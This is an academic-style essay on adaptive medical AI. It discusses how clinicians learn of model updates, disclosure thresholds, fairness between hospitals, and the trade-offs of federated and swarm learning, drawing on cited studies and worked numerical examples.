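Some philosophers would say that a doctor doesn't need to understand an update. According to computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a computer's result if a reliable process produced it. On this view, if tests show that the current version is more reliable than the doctor, the doctor should defer to it, whatever results earlier versions gave.

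Hatherley replies that few systems, if any, are demonstrably better than doctors, and that studies claiming otherwise have usually turned out to exaggerate. This premise now looks doubtful. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports a study in *Science* in which the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

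These results come from simulated cases and may not hold for real patients, and specialists might have done better than generalists. But the gap is so wide that, on the emergency cases, an update would have to lower the system's score by more than 33 percentage points before the physicians did better. For tasks like these, the objection is much stronger than Hatherley allowed, and a doctor could reasonably defer to the system without knowing what had changed.

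Hatherley's other replies are stronger. Reliability depends on the group in which it is measured, so a system that is better on average may be worse for patients at one hospital or with one disease. Test results also apply to the version tested, so a system that keeps learning needs new evidence. Finally, what matters for patients is how well clinicians and the system perform together. In *Elbow trauma in children*, eight radiologists read X-rays with and without AI. One model raised their sensitivity, the share of injuries they caught, from 0.82 to 0.88. Another lowered their specificity, the share of uninjured children they correctly cleared, from 0.86 to 0.83. Testing the models alone would not have established how they would affect the radiologists' accuracy.

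### Whether human experts are any different

One objection is that it may be a double standard to worry about this only in machines, since human experts also change their minds, often without telling colleagues why, and medical guidelines change too. Hatherley replies that unexplained changes cause trouble wherever they occur, as when shifting advice on protective equipment confused doctors early in the COVID-19 pandemic. But an expert can answer questions about a change of mind, is less likely than an AI system to change an opinion drastically because of a little new information, and affects fewer patients.

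The argument from scale is persuasive when one update changes the advice at every hospital on the same day. It is weaker for copies that learn separately, because each affects only its own site. A system updated everywhere at once is more like a guideline than an individual expert, since guidelines also affect patients everywhere. Doctors manage to follow guidelines partly because each revision has a date and a published text to compare with the last one. An adaptive system could at least provide a similar record of its changes.

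### Telling clinicians what changed

Most tools for explaining AI decisions show what influenced one version's output, for example by highlighting part of a scan. Hatherley suggests developing bi-factual explanations of why an earlier version gave one output and the current version gives another for similar patients. These would share the faults of existing explanations, which only approximate a model's reasoning and can look convincing even when the model is untrained. They would also give busy clinicians more to read.

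A simpler option is to keep the old version and run it alongside the new one. *Bringing AI to the clinic* recommends this for radiology, where a doctor comparing this year's scan with last year's needs to know whether the disease has changed or only the algorithm. The doctor could find out by running the old version on both scans, without needing an explanation of how either network works.

The way two versions are compared also affects how well people judge an update. In an experiment by Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, 280 online participants gave feedback to a software agent in a simple game. Most then watched the old and updated agents play side by side and chose which to keep. When the update had made the agent worse overall, 42.0 percent of people who watched both versions in the situation where they had given feedback chose correctly, compared with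 72.7 percent of those who watched a situation where the versions' scores differed most. Yet the first group rated the demonstration as more helpful for seeing how their feedback had changed the agent, so users' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an explanation works. A medical version would need cases with known outcomes to find the most revealing differences, and clinicians might respond differently from players of a game.

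Hatherley also considers update cards, short notices that describe a new version's performance, training data and known biases. The objection is that they would be impractical for frequent updates and too general to help with a particular patient. In *Model ChangeLists*, Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues (2024) developed a more specific method, which searches for groups of cases on which performance has changed. A person then checks and names each group. Across six updates to commercial image and language models, they found 63 instances in which an update improved performance overall but made it worse for a recognisable group. One Google model became 17.7 percentage points less accurate at tagging people in black-and-white images. A hospital could use the same approach to look for groups of patients for whom an update has changed a system's performance.

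Clinicians may not act on such notices, though. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* reports a simulated-use study of lung scans in which neither the type of introductory tutorial nor the type of AI output significantly affected radiologists' assessments. The study covered only 140 assessments, so it could have missed a modest effect.

In *Is a score enough?*, Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025) propose giving radiologists error rates alongside each score, calculated from their own hospital's past cases. For a given cutoff, the radiologist would see what share of the patients at or above it were healthy and what share of those below it had the disease. A hospital could recalculate both rates after every update, so clinicians would know how much weight to give a score. Bernstein and colleagues have not yet tested whether this improves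 diagnosis. The Norwegian results also suggest that the rates would be of limited help, because they can stay almost the same while many individual patients' scores change.

### Limiting what changes

Developers can also make updates more compatible by penalising new errors during training, though Hatherley warns that this tends to reduce the improvement in accuracy. In the earlier example, suppose the maker could instead release a version that gets 880 cases right, including 845 of the 850 that the old version got right. The team would be right in 965 cases before relearning and 976 afterwards, compared with 910 and 980 for the more accurate version. The team would therefore get 55 more cases right before relearning and four fewer afterwards, which is worthwhile if updates are frequent.

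The trade-off may not always be this steep. In *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, Ötles and Denton (2023) developed a measure for models that rank patients by risk. It is the fraction of patient pairs ordered correctly by the old model that the new model also orders correctly. When they took this measure into account in training models of hospital mortality, compatibility rose slightly, by 0.019, with no apparent loss of discrimination, the ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients. Both measures require knowing the right answer, which is a problem for conditions such as sepsis that have no agreed definition.

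Hatherley thinks that, until something better is available, the best choice in high-stakes settings may often be interpretable models, which are simple enough for users to follow. A small decision tree is one example. If an update lowered the age at which the tree recommends a scan from 75 to 70, a doctor could see the change in the tree itself. Miller and Blume's comparison of logistic regression with neural networks suggests that simple models may also change less. Hatherley notes that researchers disagree about how much accuracy is lost by using simple models. The recommendation is sensible where they do about as well as complex ones, but it is hard to see how a small decision tree could replace a system that questions patients and orders tests across the whole of medicine.

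### Disclosure above a threshold

Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, try to decide which updates clinicians need to hear about. Reporting every change would overload them, while reporting none would leave their habits out of date. They propose that a maker choose several measures of how well a system works, such as accuracy, robustness and the effectiveness of human oversight, and record them as a list $m(t)$ at each time $t$. Some changes are serious enough to require reassessment or a return to the old version. For the rest, the maker calculates the distance $\Delta$ between the current measurements and those at installation, $t_0$, and tells users about the update if

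$$\Delta\big(m(t_0), m(t_i)\big) > \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a threshold chosen for the setting.

Their example is an invented system that helps emergency doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or monitor and reassess. After eight months, new scanner software alters the images, and the maker retrains the model. Overall accuracy rises slightly, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate strokes. Under the proposal, a banner on the screen would warn that transfer advice for patients over 75 may have changed. Doctors could tap for details, and auditors would have a full record. Without these measures, a junior doctor might follow mistaken advice four days after the update, and nobody could show that the doctor had known about the change.

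The banner shows where the system changed but not why, so the update would remain opaque under Hatherley's 2025 definition. Ferrario and Hatherley deal with this by requiring only that users understand the difference well enough to respond appropriately, even without a full causal explanation. This is a better standard because a stroke doctor deciding whether to double-check a recommendation mainly needs to know which patients the change affects.

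The rule works only if the maker measures the right things. Suppose that overall accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.91 and the share of patients over 75 whom the system recommends for transfer rises from 0.30 to 0.38. If $\Delta$ is the sum of the absolute differences, it equals 0.09, which exceeds a threshold of 0.05 and triggers the banner. If the maker tracks only overall accuracy, $\Delta$ is 0.01 and no banner appears. Ferrario and Hatherley leave the choice of measures and thresholds to be justified case by case, and they have not tested the proposal with clinicians.

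Comparing every version with the one first installed is also questionable. If the transfer share rises from 0.30 to 0.34 and then falls to 0.26, the second update changes it by 0.08, but neither version differs from the original by more than 0.05. Once a system has moved past the threshold, every later update triggers a notice, even if it changes almost nothing. The maker could avoid both problems by comparing each new version with the one it replaces and with the last one clinicians were told about, and sending a notice if either difference exceeds the threshold.

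Ferrario and Hatherley limit the proposal to changes over time. A doctor who moves between hospitals would need a comparison of the two hospitals' current copies of the system, which neither hospital could make from its own records. The maker could run both copies on the same test cases and give the doctor a similar notice on arrival.

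## Fairness between sites, and the choice between local and shared learning

Differences between copies also matter to patients who never change hospital, because one copy may serve its patients better than another. Hatherley and Sparrow think local learning could reduce or increase inequality. The data used to train locked models often include few members of minority groups, so these models may serve those groups badly. A copy that keeps learning at a clinic with many such patients could correct this. But a copy could also develop biases that are stronger, more numerous or more harmful than those of copies elsewhere.

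A copy could also stop improving because training adjusts its parameters in small steps and can get stuck in a local minimum, where no small step helps even though a better setting exists. If other copies keep improving, the stuck copy may become effectively obsolete.

If two copies start out right for 84 percent of patients and only one rises to 92 percent, patients at the hospital with the stuck copy are no worse off than before. But they still have a reasonable complaint if the maker could cheaply give their hospital the better version. Replacing the copy would usually fix a local minimum, but it wouldn't fix a shortage of data. Small hospitals give their copies fewer cases to learn from, so those copies will probably fall behind more often.

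### Whether change over time can be unfair

Hatherley and Sparrow hope that, with suitable regulation, continued learning will improve outcomes, so they infer that change over time in itself "should not raise issues of equity". But an update can improve average accuracy while making care worse for one group. Suppose a system is right for 80 percent of a hospital's 900 majority patients and 80 percent of its 100 minority patients. An update raises accuracy to 86 percent for majority patients but lowers it to 70 percent for minority patients. Overall accuracy still rises, from 80 to 84.4 percent. This could happen even if every hospital ran the same version.

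Hatherley and Sparrow could reply that the unfairness comes from the update's unequal effects, not from change itself. That is true, but it applies equally to synchronic variation, since copies that differ but serve their patients equally well are not inequitable either. Hatherley and Sparrow also say elsewhere that an evolving system may acquire new biases. Their claim is therefore best read as a hope about well-regulated updates, whose effects someone would have to check group by group.

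### How federated learning works

Hatherley and Sparrow propose federated learning as a remedy for differences between copies. Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues describe the usual procedure in *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025). A central server sends the current model to the participating hospitals. Each hospital trains the model on its own records and returns the adjusted parameters, while the records stay at the hospital. The server averages the parameters and sends the result back to every hospital, and the cycle repeats.

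The most common method, federated averaging, gives more weight to hospitals with more data. If hospital $k$ has $n_k$ training cases out of a total of $N$, and returns parameters $w_k$, the new shared parameters are

$$w = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\, w_k.$$

Suppose one hospital has 9,000 cases and another has 1,000. If local training sets a parameter to 2.0 at the large hospital and 5.0 at the small one, the shared value, weighted by number of cases, is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 5.0 = 2.3.

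Both hospitals then use the same parameters, so the same record gets the same output at either. The next round produces new parameters, so the output can still change over time. Federated learning therefore removes synchronic variation but leaves diachronic evolution, and each update now reaches every hospital at once. Synchronic variation can remain, however, because Hatherley and colleagues note that some variants, designed for sites that record different kinds of information, give each site its own model.

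### What it takes to share a model

Hatherley and Sparrow recognise that federated learning will often be impractical. Many hospitals may be unable to afford the computing equipment and standardised data it requires. If hospitals have to process their own records before the model can use them, differences in processing can bring back some of the variation. An implant would have to transmit what it had learned and accept updates from outside, which puts the patient's privacy at risk and gives hackers a way to cause physical harm. In such cases, they say, users must either accept synchronic variation or do without adaptive systems.

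The experience of a Nordic-Baltic network suggests that organisation can be a bigger obstacle than equipment. From 2022 to 2025, nine institutions in five countries worked on training language models to find medical implants and adverse drug reactions in clinical notes. Peltonen and Chomutare (2026), in *Federated learning’s uncomfortable truth*, report that firewall settings alone took weeks and that the partners spent months on a common model and code of conduct. Every site needed people who could run and debug the software. Europe had no legal framework for health data networks that span several countries, and it was unclear who would own a jointly trained model.

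Peltonen and Chomutare prefer federated learning to collecting all the data in one place, but they warn that it may increase inequality, because well-resourced institutions can come to dominate a network. They suggest letting other institutions join for selected tasks, with support from the full partners. This would include more hospitals, though perhaps not on equal terms.

Simple models need much less infrastructure. Sommers, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FedMann*, trained a logistic regression model across the US Veterans Affairs health system and Boston Medical Center, a hospital that serves many poorer patients. Staff exchanged parameter files through a shared repository and completed three rounds in about 30 minutes, excluding the work of preparing the records. The model had only 29 parameters, and checking those of a large neural network by hand would be impractical.

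### Who gains and who loses from a shared model

Even hospitals that can afford to share a model may not all benefit from it. Aggregation bias is the harm done when a single model serves some or all groups worse than separate models would. It can arise because diseases, symptoms and side effects occur at different rates in different groups. Hatherley and Sparrow conclude that preventing synchronic variation involves choosing between the health of dominant groups and that of marginalised ones.

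In an invented example, a large site has 9,000 patients and a small one has 1,000.

| Model | Right at large site | Right at small site | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate local models | 8,100 (90%) | 840 (84%) | 8,940 |
| One shared model | 8,280 (92%) | 740 (74%) | 9,020 |

The shared model is right for 80 more patients overall than the local models, but for 100 fewer at the small site. A utilitarian, who adds up benefits regardless of who receives them, would choose the shared model, assuming every error does the same harm. An egalitarian would choose the local models, because the gap in accuracy between the sites is 6 percentage points with the local models and 18 with the shared one.

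Giving priority to the worst off means counting a benefit for more when it goes to someone who is worse off. The shared model gives 180 more correct answers than the local models at the large site and 100 fewer at the small one. On this view, the local models are therefore the better choice if a correct answer at the small site counts for more than 1.8 times as much as one at the large site. That assumes the small site's patients are worse off, which accuracy figures alone can't show, since the small site could be an expensive private clinic.

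If a shared model were right for 95 percent of patients at the large site and 85 percent at the small one, both sites would do better than with local models, but the gap between them would grow from 6 to 10 percentage points. A strict egalitarian would have a reason to object to the change, while someone who gives priority to the worse off would welcome it.

The dominant and marginalised groups that Hatherley and Sparrow contrast also don't correspond exactly to hospitals. A marginalised group may be concentrated at one clinic, where local learning could help it, or it may be a small minority everywhere. For example, if 50 hospitals each see ten patients a year with a rare condition, a local copy learns from ten patients a year and a shared model learns from 500, so shared learning may serve these patients better.

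### More than two options

The sites in the example don't have to make the same choice. If the large site used the shared model and the small site kept its own, 9,120 patients would get a correct answer, more than if both sites used the shared model or both kept their own. Each site would do at least as well as under its better option. The drawback is synchronic variation and all the monitoring it requires.

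Hospitals can also tune a shared model on local records, which brings back synchronic variation too. Or the server can give more influence to the sites that the current model serves worst. Hatherley and colleagues warn that this may level down, equalising performance by making the model worse at the better-served sites.

Recent evidence suggests that small hospitals usually gain from sharing. *Exploring the limits of localization* (Cao, Balczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared models for predicting kidney injury after heart surgery, using 43,926 training cases from 23 American hospitals. For kidney injury of any severity, purely local models had an overall AUC of 0.770, compared with 0.826 for a federated model and 0.856 for a model trained on pooled records. A local model was not the best option at any of the 23 hospitals evaluated. It beat the federated model at one hospital for kidney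 injury of any severity and at no more than five for the more severe grades. These were mostly the largest hospitals, and the differences were small.

Five hospitals had too few cases to train a local model. The federated model still reached an AUC above 0.80 at three of them when predicting any kidney injury. Cao and colleagues used a form of federated learning in which another model learns to combine the predictions of all the hospitals' models, so their results may not apply to parameter averaging. The hospitals were also fairly similar, which makes aggregation bias less likely.

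Three other studies report figures for individual sites. Sommers and colleagues predicted which patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, would miss recommended treatment. *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* (2025) compares models at two Florida centres, and the figures below are for predicting prolonged stays in intensive care. *Simulating Federated Learning to Enable Multi‐Hospital Collaboration for Lumbopelvic Alignment Estimation* (2025) covers spine and pelvis measurements and identifies hospitals by codes such as BCN.

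| Site | Measure | Local | Federated | Federated, then tuned locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | AUC | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Boston Medical Center | AUC | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Gainesville | AUC | 0.90 | 0.90 | – |
| Jacksonville | AUC | 0.89 | 0.87 | – |
| BCN (more images) | Mean error | 5.87° | 5.05° | – |
| BOR (more images) | Mean error | 6.51° | 4.87° | – |
| IST (fewer images) | Mean error | 11.14° | 5.42° | – |
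| MAD (fewer images) | Mean error | 16.49° | 6.93° | – |

The spine hospitals with few images gained most. Jacksonville most resembles the small site in the invented example, but its loss was only 0.02. A model trained on both Florida centres' pooled records also matched Jacksonville's local model, at 0.89. The loss may therefore have come from federated training rather than from using one model for both centres.

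Boston Medical Center contributed only 261 patients, compared with 4,887 from Veterans Affairs, so the differences there are too small to interpret. Because the sites were weighted by size, Boston had about 5 percent of the influence on the shared model. When Sommers and colleagues weighted the two sites equally, the AUC in Boston rose from 0.68 to 0.70, again within the margin of error, but the predicted probabilities matched actual rates less well.

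Tuning a shared model at each site may produce less divergence than training separate models. The model trained only on Boston patients had an AUC of 0.64 on Veterans Affairs patients, but Boston models that started from the shared parameters reached 0.69 to 0.70. Models with similar average performance can still disagree about individual patients, and none of these studies followed copies of a model that kept learning in clinical use.

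### Whether shared learning uses patients as mere means

Sparrow and colleagues object to shared learning on different grounds. They argue that if continued learning is research, some subjects will contribute to a system that then gives them, and people like them, worse care. They accept that research need not benefit its participants, but they think it would be very hard to justify asking people to bear risks and burdens for research that is likely to make care worse for people like them. That would violate the prohibition on using people as mere means.

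This argument seems to misidentify the cause of the harm. Patients at the small site get worse care because their hospital replaced a good local model with a worse shared one, not because they contributed data. Their data bring the shared model closer to what suits them, as when the small hospital's cases moved the parameter from 2.0 to 2.3. If the hospital contributes data but keeps its local model, its patients help others without getting worse care themselves.

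The strength of the objection also depends on consent. Someone who understands that a project will mainly help other people, and freely agrees to take part, is not obviously being used as a mere means. The objection is much stronger if an ethics committee has waived consent, or if patients must contribute to get treatment. Some ethicists think patients have a duty to contribute to health research because they benefit from earlier research, but it would be hard to argue that this duty applies to people who could expect worse care as a result.

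Cao and colleagues' findings also suggest that the usual pattern may be different. The largest hospitals gained least from sharing, and their data greatly helped the small ones. Patients at the large hospitals mostly contributed data and got little in return, which is common in research and much easier to justify than making their care worse.

### Federation opacity

Hatherley has since become more doubtful about federated learning. In *Federation Opacity and the Promise of Federated Learning in Healthcare* (*American Journal of Bioethics*, 2026), Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues use "federation opacity" to mean that nobody with a stake in a model can inspect, study or clean up all of its training data. They argue that this opacity creates problems of fairness and accountability between institutions and makes federated models especially vulnerable to data poisoning.

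The 2025 preprint, an earlier version of the article, explains how. Each hospital can see only its own records, and the developer can see none. If a hospital contributes badly labelled scans, the others may be unable to trace the resulting errors to it, and the developer may have to withdraw the model everywhere. It is also hard to tell whether a hospital is contributing its fair share. Unusual hospitals may have little influence on the average, so the model can end up biased against them. Larger datasets carry more weight, so managers may press clinicians to take time away from patients to label records.

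This weakens the case for the remedy in the 2022 article. Federated learning would give regulators one model to follow instead of many, but it would also make it harder to find out why that model failed at a particular hospital. With local learning, a hospital can at least inspect all the data its copy has learned from since installation.

Hatherley and colleagues overstate the problem in the preprint when they say that studies of federated learning cannot provide any information about the training data. Sommers and colleagues published the sex, race, age and disease stage of the patients at each site. Men made up 96.3 percent of the Veterans Affairs patients and 58.6 percent of those in Boston. Hospitals can also test a shared model on their own patients, but they can't compare individual records between sites. Sommers and colleagues could not check whether any patient appeared in both databases,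 or train a model on the pooled records to measure how much accuracy they had lost by using federated learning.

### Swarm learning and governance

Bak, Madai and colleagues (2024) argued in *Federated learning is not a cure-all for data ethics* that keeping data local leaves many ethical problems unsolved. In *Does Swarm Learning Solve Federation Opacity?*, a reply to the 2026 article, Bak, Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues (2026) consider swarm learning, which has no central server. Hospitals train locally and exchange parameters directly. At set intervals, the network's software chooses a temporary leader, which combines the parameters and sends the result to all participants. A blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, logs who contributed and when.

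The log helps with accountability, but Bak and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show whether a hospital's data were good. They want the hospitals to agree beforehand on data standards, quality checks, legal liability and who investigates when something goes wrong. They also reject the idea that hospitals with more data or computing power should automatically benefit more, because a small centre may treat patients who are poorly represented in the other hospitals' data. All but one of these researchers take part in a swarm learning project, so they may be somewhat optimistic about the method, but their emphasis on governance seems right. Swarm learning still produces one averaged model, so it doesn't by itself reduce aggregation bias.

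In *Whose Federation? Federation Opacity Through a Global Health Lens*, Viens, Dolatabadi and Kong (2026) worry about networks that include both rich and poor countries. They ask whose diseases a shared model mainly reflects, which institutions have the resources to shape it, and who can tell whether taking part brings real benefit. Opacity makes these inequalities harder to see and contest. Under size weighting, a clinic with 5 percent of the cases gets about 5 percent of the influence, however different its patients are. The clinic could protect its patients by testing each version of the model before adopting it, but that takes trained staff, computers and reliable records of patient outcomes, which poor clinics are least likely to have.
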